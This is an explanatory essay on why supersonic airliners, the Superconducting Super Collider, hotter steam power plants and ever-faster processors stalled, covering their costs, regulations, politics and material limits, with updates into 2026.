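In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how well people would tolerate sonic booms. Military aircraft produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). At the end, most residents said they could accept repeated booms, but 27 percent said they could not. No airline could plan a national network if more than a quarter of the people under it found the noise intolerable. Booms over other cities had already broken windows and drawn thousands of complaints.

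In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special permission. The agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the aim was to limit noise, but researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and the agency could not reliably monitor or control boom levels. It therefore limited speed, which was easy to check.

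The ban on supersonic flight over land ended the prospects for supersonic airliners on routes such as New York to Los Angeles, because it removed the only reason to buy one. But the ban doesn't fully explain the halt. Supersonic flights over the ocean remained legal, and Concorde still lost money on every ocean route except London to New York. Congress also stopped funding the 2707 two years before the ban, and Pan Am and TWA dropped Concorde shortly before it, though this timing is weaker evidence because everyone already expected a ban.

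The Soviet Union flew the Tu-144 over its own territory and still withdrew it, but the Tu-144 was a poor aircraft, so its failure is weak evidence about better ones. In the 1990s NASA and American manufacturers tried again with a 300-seat aircraft for ocean routes only. They ended the programme in 1999, when they could not meet the airport noise limits they expected or match the cost per seat of ordinary airliners.

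The ban made the economics worse by removing a large part of the market, which left fewer aircraft to share the cost of development. Airport noise limits had a less direct effect, by pushing designers towards heavier and less suitable engines. But the aircraft also failed on ocean routes, where supersonic flight was legal, so the halt was mainly economic.

### How British Airways made money with Concorde

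British Airways and Air France lost money on Concorde in almost every one of its first five years of service. British Airways had expected each aircraft to fly 7.5 hours a day, but the average was 2.6. The airline later earned an operating profit by limiting scheduled flights to New York, adding charters, raising fares and dropping unnecessary overheads, such as some fatigue tests that had become pointless because the aircraft flew so little.

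An operating profit means only that ticket sales exceeded the costs of flying, such as fuel, crews and maintenance. British Airways did not have to recover the cost of developing Concorde, and its operating profit excluded the price of the aircraft. The last Apollo flights had been cheap because their development and hardware were likewise already paid for. Anyone proposing a successor to Concorde would have to recover both development and purchase costs. A single route was worth flying for an airline that already owned a handful of old aircraft, but it was far too small a market to justify designing a new airliner.

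Concorde service ended soon after this business weakened. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, and both airlines grounded their fleets for modifications. Passenger flights resumed late in 2001, just after the 11 September attacks had reduced air travel. Air France, which had never done as well with Concorde as British Airways, wanted to stop flying it. British Airways would then have had to pay nearly twice as much for maintenance and spare parts, and it flew its last Concorde passengers in October 2003.

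### The sunk-cost error

In the 1970s biologists named a mistake in reasoning after Concorde. People commit the Concorde fallacy, better known as the sunk-cost error, when they continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. That money is gone whatever they decide, so they should compare only the remaining cost with the benefit of finishing.

Suppose a government has spent 500 million pounds on an aircraft, needs 300 million more to finish it, and expects 100 million from sales. It should stop and write off the 500 million, because continuing would lose another 200 million. If finishing cost only 50 million, it should continue, even though the whole project would still lose 450 million. British Airways applied this reasoning correctly when it ignored Concorde's original cost and kept flying it.

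It is less clear that the governments themselves committed the Concorde fallacy. Under the treaty, a country that withdrew might have had to pay the other hundreds of millions of pounds. In the invented example, a penalty of 250 million would make stopping more expensive than continuing. British ministers came to regret the project, but the treaty kept them in it. France had never wanted Concorde mainly for profit and saw no reason to cancel. Reluctance to admit waste may well have played a part, but the treaty and France's aims are enough to explain why the work went on.

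### Attempts at a restart

Several companies have since tried to build the supersonic aircraft that governments would not. Aerion planned a business jet, the AS2, that would fly at Mach 1.4, but the company closed in May 2021 because it could not raise enough money. According to Leeham News, General Electric adapted an existing airliner engine for the AS2 and kept a fairly large fan to meet noise rules. The adapted engine would have used about 50 percent more fuel for the same thrust than the original used at ordinary airliner speeds.

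A month later United Airlines agreed to buy 15 Overtures, airliners designed to fly at Mach 1.7, from Boom Supersonic. Fortune (2021) reported that an option on 35 more brought the total to $10 billion, or $200 million per aircraft. United would probably owe nothing beyond a deposit until the government certified the aircraft, so the order was more a sign of interest than a commitment. According to Boom Supersonic's *United Adding Supersonic Speeds with New Agreement to Buy Aircraft*, the first Overture was to be completed in 2025 and flown in 2026, with passenger service by 2029.

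So far Boom has flown only a small demonstrator, the XB-1. It exceeded Mach 1 in January 2025, and on 10 February it demonstrated a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so the shock waves bend upwards. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, the waves turn back before they reach the ground. In still air, the limit is the speed of sound at the ground (about 340 metres per second) divided by the speed of sound at altitude (about 295), which gives Mach 1.15. Favourable winds can raise it somewhat.

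NASA is trying to make the sonic boom quieter. Its X-59, a research aircraft built by Lockheed Martin, has a shape that should spread out the shock waves so that people hear a thump. It first flew in October 2025 and first exceeded Mach 1 on 5 June 2026, though the loud booms of an accompanying fighter drowned out any sound it made, according to *NASA’s X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time* (Hatfield, 2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). In a gentler version of the Oklahoma City test, NASA plans to fly it over American towns at that speed and altitude and ask residents what they think.

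The law may change before those surveys are finished. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the speed ban. The order only started the process, although Skift's *New York to London in 3 Hours?* described it as the end of the ban. On 30 June 2026 the FAA proposed the new rule, which it aims to complete by mid-2027. *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Weitering, 2026) reports that a bill on the subject was also awaiting Senate action.

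Under the proposal, an aircraft could fly at any speed over land as long as its boom's pressure at the ground did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot. The operator would have to show the FAA beforehand that it could stay within the limit, but would no longer need permission for each test area. The proposal would allow Mach cutoff because it leaves only a faint rumble, which the FAA compares to background street noise. Aircraft like the X-59 would gain less, because the agency wants more research before it permits even a soft boom above the limit. The International Civil Aviation Organization does not expect to finish its own standard for such booms until 2031.

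The proposal would restore only part of what the ban took away. At Mach 1.15 an airliner would fly about a third faster than a 747, rather than twice as fast, but would still incur most of the loss in lift-to-drag ratio that comes with supersonic flight. The proposal also leaves take-off and landing noise to a second rule, and the FAA does not expect manufacturers to apply for certification until that rule exists. The only savings the FAA quantified are about $2.4 million from processing fewer special permissions. It could not estimate the cost of keeping booms off the ground.

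### Engines, fares and demand

Boom still has no engine for Overture. It once worked with Rolls-Royce, but none of the three large jet engine makers agreed to build one, so Boom is developing its own, called Symphony. *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boom first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026. The core contains the compressor, the combustion chamber and the turbine that drives the compressor. Boom has yet to run the complete engine, with its fan, or show that it can be both quiet at an airport and economical at Mach 1.7, a combination the engineers who built the Olympus never had to achieve.

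The same core will first go into a 42-megawatt gas turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres. Boom plans to deliver the first turbine in mid-2027 and to build 50 a year by 2029, according to Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026). The turbines could provide the money and operating experience that Aerion lacked, since customers with no interest in aviation would pay for part of the engine's development. They could also take up the company's attention for years if they sell better than aircraft.

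United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, doubts that Boom's Overture will meet its 2029 target. "It's going to take longer," he said, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Yahoo! Finance's *United Airlines CEO Sets Boom Overture Odds At 50-50* reports that on another occasion he put the chance that Boom gets flying at all at 50-50, while the analyst Richard Aboulafia said it never would.

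Supersonic drag has not changed since Concorde, and Boom must still recover its development costs from a small number of sales. Its chief executive, Blake Scholl, told Skift that sceptics rely on outdated assumptions, because Concorde was a Cold War prestige project that never put commercial success first. He is right about Concorde's origins, and computers now do much of the design work that once required wind tunnels. But at $200 million for an aircraft with at most about 80 seats, an airline would pay at least $2.5 million per seat before buying any fuel. To earn that back, it would have to charge high fares and fill the seats on many routes, several times a day. Concorde never did this, even leaving aside its purchase price, and in its last years it had trouble filling seats between London and New York.

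## The Superconducting Super Collider and its successors, 1983 to 2026

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, or SSC, in October 1993, when it was about a fifth built and had already cost about $2 billion. It was to occupy an 87-kilometre underground ring around Waxahachie, Texas. Unlike Concorde, which sold tickets, the SSC would have produced knowledge, some prestige and a lot of construction work, and its supporters had to persuade Congress that these were worth the price. The case is also less clear-cut than the Moon landings, because physicists in Europe later used a smaller machine to find the particle that the SSC's designers most wanted to find.

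### What a collider's energy buys

A collider makes two beams of particles meet head-on. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. Physicists measure this energy in electron volts. A billion electron volts is 1 GeV, and a trillion is 1 TeV. Each proton in the SSC was to carry 20 TeV, for collisions of 40 TeV. The most powerful American machine of the time, the Tevatron at the Fermilab laboratory near Chicago, accelerated particles to 0.9 TeV each.

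A proton's quarks and gluons share its energy, and the collision that matters is between one of these from each side, so only a fraction of the energy is useful. *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider* (Webre, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, put the energy available for new phenomena at 3 to 4 TeV. Physicists expected to find what they were looking for at up to roughly 1 TeV. Their main target was the Higgs boson, a particle that theory needed to explain why other particles have mass. Nobody knew how heavy it was, so they had good reason to want energy to spare.

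Magnets keep the protons on their circular path, and protons with more energy are harder to bend. For a proton of energy E in TeV, a magnetic field B in tesla and a bend of radius r in kilometres, the relation is

E = 0.3 × B × r

The SSC's bending magnets were to produce a field of 6.5 tesla. A 20 TeV proton in that field follows a curve with a radius of about 10.3 kilometres, so each ring needed 64 kilometres of bending magnets. Focusing magnets, straight stretches and the halls where the beams would cross took up the rest of the 87-kilometre circumference. Webre's figure of nearly 7,700 bending magnets, each 17 metres long and divided between two rings, gives almost the same length.

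A designer who wants twice the energy can therefore double the ring or double the field. Doubling the ring takes twice as much tunnel and twice as many magnets. Stronger magnets need less tunnel, but their superconducting wire, which carries current without resistance when very cold, stops doing so if the field is too strong. As long as designers can lengthen the ring, cost rises roughly in step with energy. The physicist and historian of science Michael Riordan notes that the SSC was designed for more than 20 times the energy of the Tevatron and proved nearly 20 times as expensive (Riordan, 2016). A collider's cost therefore grows more like that of the canal across the United States than that of the filament bulb.

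### How far construction had got

American physicists recommended the Superconducting Super Collider in 1983, and President Ronald Reagan approved it in January 1987. The Department of Energy chose a site in Texas from 43 proposals in November 1988. Major construction began there in 1991.

A government advisory panel described the state of the work in May 1994, in a chronology on RootsWeb's *Superconducting Super Collider (SSC)*. Protons were to gain energy in a straight accelerator and three smaller rings before entering the main ring. Builders had finished the tunnel for the straight accelerator and 90 percent of the tunnel for the first small ring, and had started on the second ring's tunnel. The third ring, almost 11 kilometres around, was still being designed. For the main ring, contractors had dug 17 shafts and bored about 23 kilometres of tunnel in less than a year.

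Evidence that the SSC would work was improving while its support in Congress collapsed. The magnets were the hardest part. Webre reported in 1988 that only two of eight prototype bending magnets were even partially successful. By August 1992 a string of five improved ones worked together with a focusing magnet, and the panel found "no technical show-stoppers" at the time of the cancellation. The panel spoke for physicists who wanted such machines, and nobody had yet mass-produced the magnets. But the SSC's opponents mostly accepted the science too. Sherwood Boehlert, the New York congressman who led them, called it good science but not "affordable science", according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993).

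### From $4.4 billion to $11 billion

The official estimates of the SSC's cost used different prices and left out different items. People often quote the rise in cost without accounting for these differences.

| Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $4.4 billion | Prices of 1988 |
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | The same plan with expected inflation, finishing in 1996 |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Further allowance for inflation |
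| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | Redesigned machine, finishing in 1999 |
| May 1993 | more than $11 billion | Omitted items added, finishing about three years later |

The first two figures are the same estimate. The Scientist's *The High Cost of Bringing Up Baby* also attributes the $5.9 billion figure to inflation during construction. Congress had postponed the start, which probably explains much of the increase from $5.3 billion.

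The increase to $8.25 billion was real. The main ring would have to keep protons circulating for about ten million turns before accelerating them to full energy. Over that many turns, small flaws in the magnetic field can push protons into the wall of the pipe. Computer simulations and experience with magnets for HERA, a German accelerator, convinced the designers that the original 40-millimetre opening through the magnets left too little margin. They widened it to 50 millimetres and doubled the energy at which protons would enter the main ring, which required a more powerful accelerator to feed it. Roy Schwitters, the laboratory's director, told the Houston television station KHOU that the extra centimetre alone added $1 billion. He also said the early designers had left out important parts of the project because they assumed it would be built at Fermilab, which already had them.

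Physicists could have kept the better magnets and built fewer of them. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, proposed reducing the collision energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars. An advisory panel unanimously kept it at 40 TeV, mainly to be sure of finding the Higgs boson or whatever played its role.

Congress's auditors explained the last rise. Rezendes (1993), in *Federal Research*, told a House subcommittee that the $8.25 billion estimate had left out more than $1.2 billion. The largest omissions were $543 million for detectors, the instruments that record the collisions, and $400 million for running the smaller accelerators before the main ring was ready. The Energy Department replied, correctly, that it had always left such costs out of its accelerator estimates. The auditors had complained about this practice in 1986.

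President Bill Clinton's decision to spend less each year and finish about three years later added another $1.6 billion to the cost. A delay means paying managers and maintaining buildings for longer, while prices rise. The SSC laboratory calculated that with $650 million a year from the federal government, the collider would be finished 18 months late and cost $570 million more. With $550 million a year, it would never be finished, because overheads and inflation would eventually consume most of the money. Clinton planned to spend $551 million in 1995 and promised larger sums for later years.

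The estimate rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to $11 billion in 1993. About $1.5 billion of the increase was allowance for inflation, $2.4 billion came mostly from the redesign, $1.2 billion from omitted items and $1.6 billion from the slower schedule. Only the redesign money, a little over a third of the increase, paid for a different machine. Schwitters argued in 1994 that critics had manipulated the figures and that a realistic budget was $6 billion to $8 billion, The Harvard Crimson reported. He had a point about the comparisons, but his range was below the government's 1991 figure. Rezendes also warned that the estimate was likely to rise by at least another $600 million, and more than 80 percent of the work remained.

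### Why Congress changed its mind

In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with construction. In June 1992 it voted 232 to 181 to stop, but the Senate rescued the project. The House voted to stop again in June 1993, and on 19 October it rejected a compromise with the Senate by 282 to 143, which ended the project. Historians and participants have offered at least a dozen explanations for the cancellation.

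Thomas Kirk, the SSC laboratory's deputy director during its closure, did not think the rising cost had killed the project, though most lists of reasons begin with it. At a panel discussion described by Raddick, he said that other large physics projects had doubled in cost during their design and still got the money to finish. The record supports him. According to Webre, the two Fermilab projects immediately before the SSC ended up 64 and 122 percent above their first estimates, after allowing for inflation, and both went into service. But those projects were much smaller, and doubling the cost of a project the size of the SSC creates a different kind of problem. Even at the 1988 estimate, the SSC would have needed about $600 million a year at its peak, equal to 13 percent of all federal spending on basic research in the physical sciences.

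The Energy Department counted on $1.7 billion from foreign governments to help pay for the SSC, but GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) found that it had received about $15 million in pledges, labour and materials, from India, Russia and China. Europe had its own plans. Japan was the main hope, but the Japanese wanted to know whether Congress would keep supporting the project, while members of Congress were asking whether Japan would pay. The Reagan administration had also made joining unattractive. Its energy secretary told reporters in 1987 that the SSC would be "an American project", according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013), and other countries had no say in the design or the site.

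In early 1993 the new energy secretary wanted Clinton to write to Japan's prime minister and ask for $1 billion for the SSC. Riordan found that White House staff advised against it, partly because the letter might suggest that the collider mattered more than Japanese aid to Russia, and nobody sent it. Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, doubts that the missing money was decisive, though a billion dollars might have saved the project. Congress had always wanted foreign governments to pay toward the collider but had not wanted to give their companies the jobs and technology.

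The federal deficit is harder to dismiss as a reason for the SSC's cancellation. A 1990 law limited the growth of federal spending and prevented Congress from moving defence savings into research. Every dollar for the SSC now seemed to come from some other scientist's budget, and several eminent physicists from other fields testified against it. Senator Bennett Johnston, its chief defender, blamed the many new members elected in 1992 on promises to cut spending, but the collider would have lost without their votes. New members opposed it by 81 to 32, and returning members opposed it by 200 to 111, according to Kevles's count.

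Kevles, a historian at Caltech, gives most weight to the end of the Cold War. Since 1945 Congress had paid for particle physics partly in case it produced another surprise like the atomic bomb. With the Soviet Union gone, that insurance seemed unnecessary. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have kept funding the collider if the country still faced such a rival. As with Apollo, the government had less to gain once the competition ended.

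The space station doesn't fit this argument well, because it too had grown expensive and lost its Cold War rival, yet Congress kept it. AIP attributed its survival to the far greater number of jobs it supported, in far more places. SSC money reached most states, but most of the large contracts went to five of them, with Texas far ahead. *The Superconducting Super Collider* (Thomas, 2025) reports that more than half the states had taken steps to compete for the site, and that interest in Congress declined once Texas won. A member from Kansas or New York could see that local taxpayers would help pay for the SSC and get very little back.

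Riordan's *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (2000) paid special attention to the end of the Cold War and the deficit, but by 2016 he had concluded that the SSC was too large for one country to build. His argument begins with the choice of 40 TeV, which he considers mainly political, because Reagan's officials wanted to leap ahead of Europe. A project that expensive could not go straight to Fermilab, because every state would demand a chance to bid. The winning site had no laboratory, and he estimates that creating one added about $2 billion to the cost. Too few senior physicists would move there, so the project hired engineers from the shrinking defence industry, who clashed with the physicists. The laboratory had no working system for tracking costs until late 1992, by which time Congress thought the project was out of control.

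This account is persuasive because it connects the bad management, the cost and the need for foreign money. It is weaker as a claim about what a nation can afford, since the United States had paid many times more for Apollo when it wanted a Moon landing badly enough. Riordan's alternative, a collider of about 20 TeV or a cheaper extension of Fermilab, is also easier to propose in hindsight. He acknowledges that opponents were already asking why American physicists didn't just join the European project, and a smaller American machine would have made that question harder to answer.

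The House backed the SSC in 1989, when it already had a single home state and almost no foreign money, so those two facts alone can't explain why it later lost support. Over the next three years its estimated cost rose by 40 percent, Congress capped discretionary spending, the economy went into recession and the Soviet Union dissolved. These changes came too close together to tell from the votes which mattered most, but none of them made the machine harder to build.

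Cancelling the collider saved nothing at first, because Congress provided $640 million to close the project, exactly what Clinton had requested to continue it that year. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) reports that the Energy Department later reduced its estimate of the closing costs to $568 million, not counting Texas's claim for a $539 million refund. Two small contracts continued because finishing the parts was cheaper than cancelling the contracts. Technical advisers recommended letting the tunnel fill with water.

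### A smaller collider in an old tunnel

In the 1980s CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was already digging a 27-kilometre tunnel for a machine that would collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles. From 1984 it planned to install a proton collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in the same tunnel later. Because the tunnel's size was fixed, the LHC's designers had to use stronger magnets, of about 8.3 tesla, to reach 7 TeV per beam.

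The LHC was the riskier design. Webre wrote in 1988 that its magnets were just beyond existing technology, and he rated the SSC as the safest of the options before Congress. But he also estimated that the United States could join the LHC for $600 million to $1 billion, while building the SSC would cost it at least $4.5 billion.

CERN's governing council approved the LHC in 1996, with money from more than 20 countries, including the United States. The estimated cost then rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs to more than 4.3 billion by 2009. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb explain that the project survived because CERN already had the tunnel and experienced staff, one physicist managed the project throughout, and the member governments dealt with a large overrun in 2001 inside the council instead of voting each year on whether to continue. Including labour and donated equipment, the LHC cost nearly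 $10 billion.

In July 2012 CERN announced that the LHC had found the Higgs boson while running at 7 to 8 TeV, about half its design energy and a fifth of the SSC's. The particle was light, at 125 GeV (0.125 TeV), and the LHC compensated for its lower energy with more intense beams, which produce more collisions. John Gunion, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, told Scientific American that the SSC would have made about half as many Higgs bosons as CERN saw. CERN was still fortunate, because the LHC might have missed a much heavier Higgs. Kevles reported in 1995 that physicists gave the LHC only a small chance of finding the particle.

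Particle physics halted in 1993 by some measures but not by others. Physicists continued the search that had justified the SSC and found the Higgs boson. The record for collision energy rose from just under 2 TeV at the Tevatron to nearly 14 TeV at the LHC. The United States gave up building the most powerful machines, though its physicists work at CERN and its government helped pay for the LHC. But nobody has built a 40 TeV collider, so the economic halt to that step has lasted 33 years. The LHC, a smaller step taken elsewhere, greatly reduced the loss to science.

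### The Future Circular Collider

On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council named the Future Circular Collider as its preferred successor to the LHC, which is due to close in 2041. The new collider would smash electrons into positrons in a ring 91 kilometres around, slightly longer than the SSC's. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) gives the price as 15.3 billion Swiss francs, or about $19 billion. A review completed in November 2025 found no technical barriers.

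The new machine would reach only 365 GeV, a small fraction of the LHC's record energy, because electrons are so light that they radiate away much of their energy when they go round a bend, even in a ring this large. But electrons have no smaller parts, so all their energy goes into the collision and the results are much easier to interpret. CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) says the collider should make about 2.7 million Higgs bosons over 15 years, which would let physicists measure the particle very precisely. A 100 TeV proton collider could use the tunnel afterwards. If the first machine starts in about 2045 and runs for its full 15 years, the second can't start before about 2060, about 60 years after the SSC was due to open.

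CERN cannot pay for the new ring from its normal budget and needs several billion francs more. Private donors, including the Breakthrough Prize Foundation and a fund set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, have pledged $1 billion, about 5 percent of the cost. CERN could save about 15 percent, or 2.3 billion francs, by building half as many collision points, using less power and not studying the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Further cuts are hard because more than a third of the money is for digging the tunnel, and a shorter tunnel would mean a different collider.

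The council plans to decide by 2028, once CERN's managers have a funding plan and the host countries, France and Switzerland, have consulted the public, according to CERN (2026). Germany, the largest contributor, has doubted that the project is affordable, and European governments are spending more on defence and ageing populations. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reports that CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, argued in October that the work could advance superconductors for energy and medicine. The SSC's supporters made similar promises. They linked magnetic resonance imaging to accelerator research, and lost some credibility when the Nobel laureate Nicolaas Bloembergen told Congress that the technology had mainly come from elsewhere.

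China had planned a collider similar to CERN's, 100 kilometres around, and might have started it much sooner. It left the project out of its plan for 2026 to 2030, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences backed a smaller, lower-energy machine instead. Chinese physicists still seem to want the larger one. Wang Yifang, who leads the project, said his group would propose it again in 2030 unless CERN's collider had been approved by then, in which case they would give up their own and try to join. CERN could then gain funding from a country that never contributed to the SSC, although Wang would first have to persuade the government in Beijing. His plans also cast doubt on the claim by local opponents of CERN's ring that China would not have dropped a project of real scientific interest (Pedrero, 2025, *CERN upbeat as China halts particle accelerator mega-project*).

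## Two limits of physics and materials, for comparison

A collider's cost rises roughly in proportion to its energy, but steam power plants around 1960 and computer processors around 2004 hit sharper limits. Engineers had improved each of them on one measure for decades, until a property of the materials made the next improvement either impossible or far more expensive than the last. The limit on processors was almost purely technical. Power plants are a mixed case, because the weakness of steel at high temperatures affected electric utilities mostly by raising their costs.

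### Why power plants use hot steam

A coal plant boils water, drives a turbine with the steam and then condenses the steam back into water. Its efficiency is the share of the fuel's heat that becomes electricity. No heat engine can do better than a limit set by two temperatures, that of its heat source (T-hot) and that of the place where it dumps waste heat (T-cold), both in kelvin:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T-cold / T-hot

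With a condenser at 30°C (303 K), steam at 540°C (813 K) has an efficiency limit of 63 percent, and steam at 650°C (923 K) has a limit of 67 percent. Real plants get much less, partly because the water takes in a lot of its heat before it reaches the top temperature. Higher pressure helps by raising the boiling point, so more of the heat goes in while the water is already hot. Above about 22 megapascals (MPa), or 220 times atmospheric pressure, water turns smoothly into steam without boiling, and engineers call a plant that runs above this pressure supercritical. Many plants also reheat the steam partway through the turbine.

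Gordon (1992), in *Forward into the Past*, reports that the efficiency of American steam plants rose from 3 percent in 1880 to 22 percent in 1947 and about 33 percent in the late 1950s, where it stayed. He puts the theoretical limit for these plants at about 48 percent, and the best reached 40 percent. AI Impacts' data on steam plants also stops rising in 1960.

### Eddystone 1

The first American supercritical unit, Philo 6 in Ohio, used steam at 31 MPa and 621°C, according to ASME's *#228 Philo 6 Steam-Electric Generating Unit*. Eddystone 1, which the Philadelphia Electric Company put into service in February 1960, was designed to go further, with steam at 34.5 MPa and about 650°C and two reheats to 565°C.

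Steel under load at such temperatures stretches slowly, a process called creep, until it breaks. Nobody had measured creep under exactly these conditions, so the designers extrapolated. ASME's *#226 Eddystone Station Unit #1* reports that their extrapolations proved highly accurate. Other properties of the metal caused the trouble. The hottest parts needed austenitic stainless steel, which is strong when hot but expands a great deal and conducts heat poorly. The inside of a thick pipe or valve therefore heated and cooled faster than the outside, and the strain eventually cracked it. Corrosion also damaged the boiler tubes.

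The company eventually ran the unit at about 32 MPa and 610°C. Even so, few plants had more extreme steam conditions for decades, and Eddystone 1 stayed in service until 2011. It is hard to call the step either feasible or infeasible, because the power station worked but couldn't keep to its design temperature.

### What hotter steam cost the utilities

Most American utilities never tried to follow Eddystone. According to Gordon, the general move to higher temperatures was nearly over by 1957, though pressures kept rising for another decade. Going further required exotic steels, whose cost rose steeply with each gain in efficiency. Corrosion also became fifty times as active with the temperature increase of 100°F (56°C) between typical units of the 1950s and the 1960s, and plants had to shut down more often for repairs.

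An invented example shows how quickly extra repairs could cancel the benefit. Suppose hotter steam raises a plant's efficiency from 40 to 42 percent, which saves about 5 percent of its fuel. If fuel accounts for half the price of its electricity, the saving is worth about 2.5 percent of sales. If the plant then needs 18 more days of repairs a year, it loses about 5 percent of its output. It burns no fuel on those days, so the net loss is about 2.5 percent of sales, which cancels the saving and leaves the utility still having to pay for the better steel.

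Utilities retreated from high pressure too. Supercritical units made up 63 percent of new installations in 1970–4 but only 6 percent in 1981–2. Gordon, who interviewed plant managers, attributes the retreat mainly to maintenance problems. These must have been serious, because fuel prices had risen, which should have made efficient plants more attractive. Environmental rules came too late to have started the trouble, since equipment from the early 1960s was already failing when utilities began responding to the rules after 1970. Gordon does think the rules made efficiency worse later, when plants had to run pollution controls.

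Some of this was due to haste rather than metallurgy. Before the Second World War, manufacturers tried each advance in service before designing the next, but when demand for electricity grew quickly, they began to plan further steps without waiting for experience. They recovered once they slowed down. Breakdowns kept Westinghouse equipment shipped in 1965–9 out of action 9 percent of the time after its first year, compared with 0.5 percent for equipment shipped in 1980–4. A more patient industry could probably have kept its supercritical plants, but it would still have lacked an affordable steel for 650°C.

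### Better steels, sixty years later

Metallurgists gradually raised the limit. Improved steels containing 9 to 12 percent chromium, which expand less than stainless steel and conduct heat better, made plants at around 600°C practical, first in Japan and Europe and later in China. On 8 June 2026, the state-owned China Datang began commercial operation of a unit at Yuncheng, in Shandong province, that reheats its steam to 631°C. Seetao's *The world's first 630 ℃ secondary reheating unit* (2026) gives its pressure as 35.5 MPa and its design efficiency as 50.05 percent. The unit depends on a new Chinese steel called G115, which builders first had to learn to weld. CGTN's *World's first 630℃ thermal power unit passes test in China* (2026) counts this among the project's main achievements.

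The steam enters the first turbine at 616°C, according to the Chinese news report *世界首台！“四川造”630℃二次再热百万机组投产发电* (文, 2026). That is still 34 degrees cooler than Eddystone's designers intended in the 1950s. A unit under construction at Yuhuan, in Zhejiang province, would match the temperature they intended. CGTN's *China begins construction of 650°C ultra-supercritical coal power unit* (2025) gives its pressure as 35 MPa and the temperature of both its main and reheated steam as 650°C.

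Seetao calls Yuncheng the first coal project in the world above 50 percent efficiency, but that figure counts all the electricity the generator makes, including what the plant itself uses. The unit burns 256.28 grams of standard coal for each kilowatt-hour it sends out, and a kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 123 grams, so its net efficiency is about 48 percent. Power Magazine reports that testers measured 49.37 percent net at another Chinese plant, Pingshan Phase II, in December 2022. These numbers are not directly comparable with Gordon's, because when Chinese engineers count the energy in the coal, they usually leave out the heat that escapes as water vapour in the flue gas. American engineers usually include it, which makes the Chinese figure about two points higher for the same plant.

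Yuncheng's two units should together save 208,000 tonnes of coal a year compared with conventional units of the same size. At an assumed price of $100 a tonne, that is about $21 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of developing a new steel. But China builds so many coal plants that it can spread this cost widely, and its government also wants to cut emissions and stop relying on foreign alloys. American utilities in the 1960s had none of these reasons to make the investment. When some later wanted higher efficiency, they got it mostly from gas turbines, whose exhaust can raise steam for a second turbine. The best plants of this kind are now more than 60 percent efficient.

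### How chips got faster without getting hotter

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Clock speeds rose for decades without chips overheating because of rules for shrinking transistors, the switches that a voltage turns on and off. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out these rules at IBM in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They showed that if an engineer divides all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same number, and raises the concentration of added impurities in the silicon to match, the electric fields inside stay the same and the smaller transistor behaves like the larger one, only faster. They built transistors a fifth of the usual size, and their measurements matched the predictions.

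The power a chip uses in switching, all of which becomes heat, is

P = aCV²f

Here C is the chip's capacitance, or how much charge it takes to switch everything once at a given voltage, and a is the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle. V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed.

Suppose a new generation makes every dimension 1.4 times smaller, so that twice as many transistors fit into the same area. Under Dennard scaling, each transistor's capacitance C and voltage V fall by a factor of 1.4, and its switching frequency f rises by the same factor. Each transistor then uses half as much power, so the same area gives off as much heat as before. But if V stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and the heat from the same area doubles with every generation.

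### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get through. The leakage grows exponentially as the threshold voltage, the level at which the transistor turns on, falls. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold, so cutting it from 360 to 180 millivolts would multiply the leakage by a thousand. An engineer could lower the supply voltage and leave the threshold alone, but then the transistor would switch slowly.

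Dennard and colleagues had noticed in 1974 that this property did not shrink with the rest, but it hardly mattered while the leakage was tiny. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found that leakage had become large enough to count in a chip's power budget, and that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s. Designers had also raised clock speeds about twofold per generation, faster than the scaling rules allowed, and the heat per unit of area had risen about thirtyfold.

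Current also leaked through the thin insulating layer between the transistor's control electrode and the silicon. The blog post *dennard scaling a necessary condition for moores law* (2026) says this leakage became significant once the layer was less than seven atoms thick. Chipmakers solved the problem in 2007 by switching to a hafnium-based insulator, which works as well in a thicker layer. No substitute material helped with the threshold, because that leakage comes from temperature itself, so the supply voltage has stayed near one volt.

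### The Pentium that Intel could have sold

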